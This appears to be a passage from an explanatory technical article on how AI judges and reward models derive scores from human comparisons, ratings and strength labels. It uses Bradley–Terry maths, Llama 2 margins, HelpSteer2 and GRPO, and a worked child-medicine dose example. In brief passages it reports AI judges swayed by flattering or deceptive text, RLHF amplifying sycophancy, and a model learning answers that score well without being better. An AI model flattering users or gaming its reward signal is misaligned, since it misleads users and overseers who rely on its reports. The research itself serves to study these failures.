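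In another test, the researchers took the answer a judge had rated lower and made it more assertive, longer or more flattering. This changed the winner in about 35 per cent of comparisons but only 9 per cent of cases when the answers were scored singly. Single scores are therefore harder to sway with style, although a judge that rarely gives two answers different scores will also rarely reverse their order. People may also be more easily swayed by style when they compare answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research in which comparisons made both people and AI judges more biased towards superficial traits such as length and tone. It also cites evidence that single scores are easier to manipulate with text written to deceive the judge.

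The winner of a paired comparison may not be stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two answers differed by 0.19 points on a 10-point scale. It still picked winners when it compared the answers directly, but for many questions with almost no gap in scores, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

The position of an answer matters too. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied how reliably an AI judge can tell language models apart. If one judge scores answers singly, adding questions reduces the effect of each question but not the judge's tendency to favour particular models. Reliability therefore cannot exceed

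variation between models / (variation between models + variation in how judges favour models)

With six current judges, this limit ranged from 0.798 to 0.929 across four sets of questions. Comparing answers in pairs raised it to 0.986, which suggests that the judges disagreed less about which model was better than about what scores to give. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so every pair has to appear in both orders.

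Single scores sometimes rank items about as well as comparisons do. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Its single scores had a rank correlation of 0.422 with the human reviewers' scores, and a ranking built from comparisons had a correlation of 0.410, which is not a meaningful difference. The single scores were about two points too high on average, however, so a cut-off of 6 rejected only 4.3 per cent of the papers that reviewers had placed below it. With the scores from comparisons, the same cut-off rejected 66.4 per cent of them.

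This is a difference in level, which a new cut-off can correct. On all 11,513 submissions with scores, Huang and Zhou moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Single scores then matched the reviewers' decisions slightly better than comparisons did, though both did only a little better than chance. An editor who took the high scores as a sign of poor ranking might have paid for comparisons unnecessarily.

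The order did change in *Before the Action* (2026), where AI judges evaluated models that look for useful hypotheses, both by comparing their work and by scoring it from 1 to 5. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.52 and 0.82, depending on the subject. In scientific subjects, at least 95 per cent of the scores were 4 or higher, which left little room to separate good work from excellent work.

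How much such reversals matter depends on what the judgments are for. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the close pairs that cause much of the inconsistency in AI judging often matter least for recovering an overall ranking. They matter more when a reward model picks the best of 64 answers from one language model, because the top candidates are likely to be close in quality.

### Asking for a whole ranking

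An AI judge can also see several answers together and rank them. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) compared this method with single scores. They took 1,097 tasks, each with four answers in different styles, and wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suitable for a workshop with teenagers. They also reworded each prompt twice without changing what it asked for.

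A good judge should favour the answer that suits the prompt and give the same ranking however the prompt is worded. The table shows the results for two large language models and for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained specifically as a reward model.

| Judge and method | Pairs in the right order | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, whole ranking | 69.8% | 16.3% |
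| Qwen3-235B, single scores | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, whole ranking | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, single scores | 52.5% | 42.3% |
| Skywork reward model, single scores | 70.0% | 58.0% |

Asking the large models for a whole ranking made them more accurate but far less consistent. The consistency test is strict, since four answers can be ranked in 24 ways and swapping two similar answers counts as a change. Ties may also exaggerate the contrast. A tied pair counts as an error in the accuracy column, which would explain why a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, got only 43.8 per cent of pairs right with single scores, worse than guessing. A judge that gives all four answers the same score for every wording could also look consistent without ranking them.

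The Skywork model avoided most of this trade-off. It scores each answer separately, as the large models did in the single-score test, but it learned from preference data to give finely graded scores. Its results suggest that single scores are weak partly because they come from asking a general-purpose model for a number, and not only because each answer is judged alone.

### Choosing pairs that differ in the right ways

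Comparisons can reveal a preference for a quality only if some pairs differ in that quality. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the preferences a dataset can reveal its "measurable preferences" and distinguish them from those annotators actually express. Their method finds recurring differences between paired answers and describes each in words, such as "uses emojis". It then estimates how each difference relates to annotators' choices, controlling for answer length.

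The researchers applied it to seven datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. In PRISM, answers that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic won 14 points less often.

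These are correlations, so the described feature may not be what annotators disliked. Still, more choices between the same answers would give PRISM's developers little information about a quality on which those answers rarely differ. Before paying for any judgments, developers can run the first part of the method and add answers that vary in the qualities they care about. In the "peeling" example, a third answer that followed the rules would have let people comparing answers show how much the rules mattered to them.

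## Reward models trained on comparisons alone

A reward model trained only on comparisons gives every answer a numerical score, even though annotators only picked the better of two answers. The gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently people prefer one to the other. Even a minor fault therefore produces a large gap if nearly everyone notices it.

### Why developers turned to comparisons

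In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without giving it the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better behaviour, called the clips equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A reward model learned from these choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the software to earn more reward. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

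They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. One possible reason, from Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, is that how good an option seems depends on what else the system could have done, so a rater who sees only one option has little to judge it by.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons or scores train a better reward model, using computer-generated labels based on each task's true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that scores were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. Human inconsistency cannot explain these results, since no human supplied the labels. The researchers added that signs alone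 would not work for the robot tasks, because the relative sizes of the rewards matter for learning. Their reward model therefore had to infer those sizes from comparisons.

### How choices become distances

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a way to estimate the size of differences from comparisons alone, which he called the law of comparative judgment. The same weight feels a little heavier on some occasions than on others, and a person comparing two weights picks whichever feels heavier at the time. This variation often changes the choice when the weights are nearly equal, but rarely when they differ a lot. The share of choices that go each way therefore indicates the size of the difference, measured in units of the variation. Thurstone soon applied the method to attitudes, such as how strongly a statement supports or opposes capital punishment, where there is nothing physical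 to measure.

In the simplest version, impressions of every item vary independently and by the same amount. Thurstone assumed that the variation follows a bell curve. Replacing the bell curve with the similar logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model used for AI answers in much the same way:

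probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Solving for the gap gives the log-odds of the choice:

score of A − score of B = log(share choosing A / share choosing B)

| Share choosing A | Odds | Gap with the logistic curve | Gap with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 2.33 |
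| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 3.09 |

The two curves differ in spacing as well as units. The gap at 99 per cent is 4.2 times the gap at 75 per cent with the logistic curve and 3.4 times with the bell curve. The votes on a single pair cannot show which curve is right.

Large gaps are also the hardest to estimate. Changing the true share from 75 to 76 per cent changes the gap by only 0.05, while changing it from 99 to 98 per cent changes the gap by 0.70.

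To train the reward model, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log(probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one)

The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2. If 75 of 100 people choose A, their votes raise A's lead in training, the other 25 votes lower it, and the two effects balance when A leads by 1.10 points.

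The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to all of those scores does not change it. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. If a recipe scores 3 and some tax advice scores 5, the comparisons do not establish that the tax advice is the better answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns developers who want to use scores as safety thresholds that a single score is not the probability that an answer is correct.

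Developers can test the model's prediction that gaps between scores add up. If 75 per cent of people prefer A to B and 75 per cent prefer B to C, the gap between A and C should be 2.20, so 90 per cent should prefer A to C. Real choices may not fit this pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people's preferences can be circular, and that the model gives an answer the same score whatever it is compared with. The fraud and the child's injury in the jury experiments showed how much the comparison can affect people's judgments.

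### A spelling mistake and a dangerous dose

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, and the chatbot's answer misspells the medicine's name and recommends a dangerous dose. Developers ask raters to compare this answer with two versions that each correct one error. The "spelling fix" corrects the name but leaves the dangerous dose, and 99 per cent of raters prefer it to the original. The "dose fix" gives a safe dose but leaves the misspelling. Many raters don't notice that the dose has changed, so only 75 per cent prefer this version.

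If the faulty answer scores 0, the spelling fix scores 4.60 and the dose fix 1.10, so correcting the spelling earns about four times as much reward as removing the danger. The votes don't measure what is at stake for the child, because a vote from a rater who spotted the danger counts the same as a vote from one who guessed.

The error also affects the order. Nobody has compared the two fixes with each other, but their scores differ by 3.50 points, so the model predicts that 97 per cent of raters would choose the spelling fix.

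Whether they would depends on why the dose fix won only 75 per cent of the votes. Suppose that half of the raters notice the dose and always choose the safe one, while the other half see no difference and guess. If these raters compare the two fixes, the first half choose the dose fix and nearly all of the second half choose the spelling fix, so the dose fix wins with 50.5 per cent of the votes.

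No set of scores can reproduce all three results. If developers train on equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best-fitting scores are 2.10 for the spelling fix and 1.72 for the dose fix. The reward model still ranks the dangerous answer higher, although the dose fix won the direct comparison and every rater who noticed the dose chose it.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses this problem in general and proves that scores can fit the choices exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. This condition usually fails when raters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The fitted scores can then reverse the order that raters would give after careful thought. Even scores that fit perfectly can have the wrong order if raters' default preferences outweigh the differences they attend to. More votes from the same kinds of raters would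 not help, because those raters would miss the dose just as often.

Developers could ask about consequences instead of overall quality. *UtilityBench* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons of how much is at stake in different questions and turns the gaps into costs for wrong answers:

cost = 2 × e^(score − median score)

A gap of 1.10 makes the penalty for one error three times as large as for another, and a gap of 4.60 makes it 99 times as large. The comparisons determine these ratios, but the researchers explicitly chose the factor of 2, which sets the penalty for a typical error at twice the reward for a correct answer. This question would direct raters' attention to the dose, but the size of the gap would still depend on how many of them agree. If 99 per cent of people say that losing $100 is worse than losing $90, the formula makes the penalty for the larger loss 99 times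 as large.

### When each pair gets one vote

The dose example assumes that many people vote on each pair, which is rare in practice. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots. The leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison.

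One vote isn't enough to estimate what share of people would choose an answer. Training on that vote alone would widen the gap between the two answers' scores without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap stays finite largely because the same network scores many similar answers. If 1,000 pairs differ in spelling and raters choose the correct spelling in 990 of them, the network can learn a gap of about 4.60, even with only one vote per pair. This gap reflects how consistently people chose across all the similar pairs. If the network cannot distinguish dangerous doses from harmless variations in dose, it will give both about the same gap.

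Training decisions also affect the gaps. Lambert reports that developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid fitting individual votes too closely. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how the predicted probabilities can otherwise drift towards 1, and adds a penalty to limit the largest gaps.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the better clip is. Under this assumption, a 75 per cent share of the votes implies a gap between the two clips' scores of 1.25 instead of 1.10, and a 90 per cent share implies 2.83 instead of 2.20. The predicted share can't exceed 95 per cent, so no gap can explain a share of 99 per cent. The assumption is sensible, but it changes the spacing of the scores even though the votes are the same.

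Asking each rater for more comparisons does not solve the problem. Raters for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. But one person's ranking contains only one verdict on each pair, so it cannot show how often other people would disagree.

### When raters disagree

Some datasets have multiple votes per comparison. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied comparisons of short summaries of online posts. Each summary in one pair received 11 votes, while all 22 raters of another pair chose the same summary.

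The tied vote implies a gap of zero, whether all 22 raters found the summaries about equally good or half strongly preferred a short summary and half a detailed one. If the raters were split, a developer could satisfy both groups by offering each its preferred style, but the reward model learns the same gap in either case. The unanimous vote implies an infinite gap, because the log-odds of 22 to 0 are infinite.

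The researchers who collected this dataset agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 per cent on the easiest. Discussing the comparisons raised agreement to about 95 per cent. If all pairs were equally difficult, 80 per cent agreement between two people would mean that each chooses the more popular answer 89 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.1. At 95 per cent agreement, the gap would be about 3.6. Discussion can therefore widen the learned gaps even though the summaries stay the same, much as discussion raised jury awards.

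To test how agreement affects training, Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, choosing pairs with high agreement, low agreement, or a mixture like that in the full dataset. The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs was by far the least accurate. They then correlated the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries.

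| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

A reward model trained on high-agreement pairs tracked factual consistency well, while one trained on mixed pairs was better at judging whether a summary was coherent and covered the important points. Perhaps raters agree more easily on factual errors than on relevance. The datasets were small, so the exact correlations may not be reliable. But the results suggest that keeping only the pairs raters agree on changes what the reward model measures, as well as removing noise.

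### Choosing the best of several answers

The size of the gaps does not matter in best-of-*n* sampling, where a developer only picks the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method always finds the best available answer if the order is right.

Sun and colleagues provide the main evidence for the view that reward models need only the right order. They argue that learning the true reward up to a monotone transformation is enough, so developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model. They instead train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer alone, whether that answer won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

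They compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. They judged each method by its choice of the best of 500 answers, partly because reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation to repeat so many times. The classifiers did better overall and coped better with mistaken labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The results support their argument that order is enough for best-of-*n* sampling, but cannot show that it is enough for reinforcement learning.

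The experiments also included comparisons between answers to different prompts, which trained better reward models than the usual comparisons within a prompt. The improvement was largest when the two answers to a prompt were similar. In principle, comparisons across prompts could also determine the unknown constant for each prompt. Comparing a recipe with tax advice is easy for a simulated annotator, which already has a score for both, but it might be much harder for people.

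### Training with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version. This preserves earlier training and makes it harder for the model to exploit mistakes in the reward model. If training finds the ideal balance between reward and penalty, the result is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

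where β sets the strength of the penalty. The probability of an answer now depends on the size of its reward as well as its rank.

Suppose that β = 1 and that, before training, the chatbot is equally likely to write the faulty answer or the dose fix. After training, it writes the dose fix three times as often as the faulty answer, the same ratio as the raters' votes. If the faulty answer and the spelling fix are equally likely before training, it ends up writing the spelling fix 99 times as often. Halving β squares these odds, to 9 to 1 and 9,801 to 1.

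Wang and colleagues think that raw scores reward small improvements to good answers too heavily. If one answer beats a good reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time, people might hardly notice the difference. But with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's relative probability by 10. They propose replacing the score with

new reward = log(probability of beating the reference answer)

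This keeps the order but reduces the factor of 10 to 1.01. The next table applies it to the medicine example, using the scores from the first two comparisons, β = 1, and a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give any of the three answers.

| Answer | Score | Share after training on raw scores | Share with faulty answer as reference | Share with spelling fix as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
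| Faulty answer | 0 | 1.0% | 22.3% | 1.9% |
| Dose fix | 1.10 | 2.9% | 33.5% | 5.5% |
| Spelling fix | 4.60 | 96.1% | 44.2% | 92.7% |

Best-of-*n* sampling would choose the spelling fix in every column. After reinforcement learning, though, the chatbot would give the safe dose from 3 to 34 per cent of the time, depending on how the developer transformed the scores, even though every transformation keeps them in the same order. The reference answer defines what is good enough, and the votes do not determine where to set it. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used a score higher than those of about 85 per cent of the original model's answers. For harmlessness, they used a polite refusal.

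The spacing also matters when developers add scores for different qualities. Suppose one answer beats the references 90 per cent of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45 per cent of the time for one quality and 99 per cent for the other. Their raw scores have the same total because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9 and 45/55 × 99). The transformed reward favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. In experiments with a small Google language model, the transformation produced better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness at every penalty strength tested, although AI models judged the answers.

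Reinforcement learning also responds to average reward, which can conflict with how often an answer wins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers agreeing with a user can win nearly all their comparisons with answers that disagree and still have a lower average reward. In a milder example, every disagreeing answer scores 0. Four in five agreeing answers beat them 75 per cent of the time and score 1.10, while the rest win 1 per cent of the time and score −4.60. Agreeing answers then win 60 per cent of comparisons, but their average score is −0.04. A few very low scores outweigh many modestly positive ones, which is also part of the reason comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model.

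### Normalising the rewards

Some algorithms rescale rewards before using them. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the level of the scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular DeepSeek algorithm for training models to reason, does this separately for each prompt. It has the language model write a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

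The normalised rewards are −0.97 for the faulty answer, −0.41 for the dose fix and 1.38 for the spelling fix. Multiplying all the original scores by 10 would not change these rewards. But normalisation preserves the relative spacing of the scores, which can affect whether training encourages or discourages an answer. The dose fix scores higher than the faulty answer, but the spelling fix's high score raises the group's average above the dose fix's score, so training discourages the dose fix. If the three scores were 0, 1 and 2, the dose fix's normalised reward would be zero.

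Normalisation can remove differences between the reward gaps on different prompts. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to one prompt are faulty and the other half fix the dose. On another prompt, half are faulty and the other half fix the spelling. The normalised rewards are −1 and 1 on both prompts, so the difference between the gaps of 1.10 and 4.60 disappears. In this case, normalisation stops the more obvious improvement from dominating training.

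Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences, because the standard deviation is small when all the answers to a prompt have nearly the same score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises GRPO for giving questions unequal weight in this way. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that Dr. GRPO, a popular variant, omits the division, while DAPO, another, discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward. Without the division, the gap of 4.60 would again count about four times as much as the gap of 1.10.

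### A perfect order that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still work poorly for training a language model. If it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write, training does little to favour one over another. They measure this by reward variance, the variance of the scores given to answers drawn from the language model. They prove that as this variance falls, the minimum time needed to improve by a given amount grows in proportion to variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long.

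To test the theory, they treated the scores of an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five new reward models on comparisons labelled using those scores. They also made a second version of the true reward, with the scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Pairs of Pythia's answers in the right order |
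|---|---|---|
| Learned, with comparisons of Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, with comparisons of other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved Pythia significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, the correlation with improvement in true reward after one pass was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's own answers. A measure that combined variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy generally hurts, because there were only six models and one was designed to be accurate but slow.

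Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as Pythia learned to produce answers that scored well without being better. In another experiment, training with the public reward model that had the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the resulting answers to be the best. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained, because a reward model that separates one language model's typical answers may give nearly equal scores to another's.

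The main experiments used an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing might offset some of the squeezing, but it would also amplify errors in scores that are close together.

These findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues because best-of-*n* sampling only has to find the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the model by an amount that depends on the gaps between scores. Wide gaps speed up learning, but their size doesn't necessarily reflect what matters to people. In the medicine example, the chatbot would quickly learn to fix its spelling because of the 4.60 gap.

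### Comparison-trained reward models in 2026

According to the September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook, most training of AI systems on preferences still uses Bradley–Terry models, but preference training is now a smaller part of overall training. Developers put much of their effort into tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and no one has to infer a reward from votes. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned mainly from such tasks, and its developers added preference reward models for general requests in the last stage. Several newer models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, combine the skills of separately trained specialist models. The companies that make the leading models do not publish their full methods, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much those models depend on comparisons.

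Some developers replace the separate reward model with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, using a loss derived from the same Bradley–Terry formula. Others replace it with an AI judge, though Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than conventional reward models on tests designed for reward models. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) trains a judge to reason in writing before it gives a verdict, but the training objective is still the Bradley–Terry likelihood of people's choices. Better reasoning may help the judge predict which answer people will choose, but the comparisons still do not record how much the choice matters.

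## Asking how much better, or inferring it from response times

In the medicine example, comparisons alone gave the corrected spelling about four times the reward of the safe dose, because nearly every rater noticed the spelling and only half noticed the dose. A rater who spotted the danger might have called the safe answer much better, but a plain choice records only which answer they preferred. Developers can add information about preference strength by asking annotators to label it, collecting ratings of the same answers, or inferring it from signals such as response time. All of these methods require an assumption about whether different people's labels or signals mean the same thing.

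### The margin in Llama 2

Meta's annotators for Llama 2, a language model from 2023, chose the better of two answers and labelled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the developers used these labels by adding one term, a margin, to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−(chosen score − rejected score − margin)))

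Stronger preference labels get larger margins. With a margin of 3, the chosen answer has to score 3 points higher than the rejected one to bring the loss down to 0.69, which is the loss for equal scores when there is no margin. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart.

The gap between two scores then no longer equals the log-odds of the choice. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators choose answer A. The plain loss gives a gap of 1.10. If all 100 attach a label with a margin of 1, the gap becomes 1.78, and with a margin of 3 it becomes 3.70. The developers choose the margin for each label and apply it to everyone who uses that label, including annotators who call almost everything "significantly better".

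The labels do carry information. On new pairs, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice 80.7 per cent of the time for "significantly better", 67.5 per cent for "better", 60.9 per cent for "slightly better" and 54.7 per cent for the weakest label. Annotators also agreed with one another more often on pairs whose answers clearly differed. The developers found that the margin improved accuracy, especially on those pairs.

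Its successor dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the benefit shrank as the developers collected more data. They still asked raters for four levels of strength, but kept only pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better". They also used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers, which requires the scores to be in the right order but not correctly spaced.

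A filter can change what a reward model learns as much as a margin can. Suppose raters who notice the dangerous dose call the safe answer "significantly better", while all other choices in the medicine example get "slightly better". The filter would remove every comparison about spelling, leaving only votes for the safe dose. This result is good here, but the filter also removes close pairs, which matter when a reward model has to choose among several good answers.

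### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Developers could also estimate how much better one answer is by rating both and subtracting one score from the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct test of ratings against comparisons that used both kinds of data for the same prompts and answers.

Annotators saw a prompt with two answers. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they gave a preference from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote their reasons. They could not choose zero, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

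Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and rounded the result. They discarded the 10 per cent of pairs where even these three differed by more than two points, and another 22 per cent where the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most heavily. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

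| Preferences included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| Three most similar per pair, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that average zero | 0.878 |

The first figure is the best guide to how far annotators share a scale, because selecting the most similar answers would raise agreement even among people who answered at random. The selection can also remove important pairs. If one annotator notices a dangerous dose and answers 3, while two others miss it and answer −1, the pair is removed because the answers are four points apart.

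The final preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found conflicts between ratings and choices in nearly 60 per cent of pairs. One likely reason is that their raters saw one answer at a time, whereas these annotators saw both answers when giving both kinds of judgment. Comparisons still added detail, as annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

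### Two ways to use a strength label

Wang and colleagues trained one kind of reward model to predict the ratings, by minimising the squared error. This treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which a category scale does not guarantee. They trained another kind on the comparisons, using the plain loss, the margin loss with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and a new scaled loss:

scaled loss = strength × plain loss

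With the scaled loss, one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. The margin loss instead treats the label as a distance in reward. Suppose again that half of the raters notice the dose and call the safe answer "much better", while the rest guess and call their choice "slightly better". For the spelling, 99 per cent prefer the correction, and everyone uses "slightly better".

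| Loss | Reward for fixing the dose | Reward for fixing the spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Margin | 3.22 | 5.59 |
| Scaled | 1.95 | 4.60 |

Both methods bring the two rewards closer in relative terms, but neither ranks the safe dose first. Under the scaled loss, the votes about the dose count 7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, which is still far from 99 to 1. A developer could reverse the order by giving "much better" a much larger number, but the labels don't determine what that number should be.

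### What the matched test found

All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. The score is the average percentage accuracy over four categories.

| Training data | Loss or target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | All five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings | Helpfulness only | 93.0 |
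| Comparisons | Plain | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Plain | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Margin | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Scaled | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Scaled, with extrapolation | 94.1 |
| Written reasons | Reasons and verdict | 88.1 |
| Verdicts in the same set-up | Verdict only | 90.0 |

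The best model trained on ratings beat the best one trained on comparisons by 0.3 points, or about nine tasks if all tasks counted equally, so the format made little difference once the loss used the strength labels. Writing out reasons before giving a verdict lowered the score.

To combine the formats, the researchers first trained a model to predict helpfulness and then trained it further on the comparisons. The second stage raised the score only with the scaled loss; the plain loss lowered it, and the loss with a margin left it unchanged. Finally, they moved the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them.

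Data quality probably mattered more than format. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama-3-70B scored at most 60 per cent on RewardBench's hard chat questions after training on any of three older datasets, but more than 80 per cent after training on the HelpSteer2 ratings. Those datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so careful annotation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap of more than 20 points is far larger than any difference between formats in the matched test.

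The score of 94.1 was the highest among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench on 1 October 2024, ahead of 93.8 for a Skywork model. That ranking is now out of date, and RewardBench has a harder successor, RewardBench 2. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models that averaged 78.4 on the original benchmark and 52.6 on the new one.

RewardBench measures only order, so it cannot show whether strength labels improved the spacing of the scores. The two kinds of model use different scales. The model trained on ratings usually predicts a number between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so developers can set a minimum score for an acceptable answer. The best combined model's scores ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 and have no such fixed meaning.

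When the researchers trained language models directly on the comparisons, the choice of loss made little difference. Win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, were 40.4 per cent with the plain loss, 41.1 with the margin and 41.0 with scaling, each with a standard error of about 1.7. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward model raised the score on another test, Arena Hard, from 55.7 to 85.0 with one algorithm. A different algorithm with the same reward model reached only 58.6, so the large gain does not show how much the strength labels help by themselves.

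### Labels as shares of a population

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 in these losses have no definite meaning. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose one. They would tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. A tie means 50 per cent, and the strongest label means everyone. If z is the share in favour of answer A, the loss is

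loss = −z × log(probability that A wins) − (1 − z) × log(probability that B wins)

A label of 1 or 0 gives the plain loss. A label of 0.75 pulls the gap towards 1.10, the same value that 75 votes out of 100 would give.

The theory assumes that the labels people give to a pair average out to the true share, so individuals can be wrong as long as their errors cancel. The researchers compare this to Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. But everyone at the contest guessed in pounds, while annotators have no such shared unit for their labels. If most of them save the strongest label for exceptional cases, their errors will all be in the same direction, and collecting more labels will not remove them.

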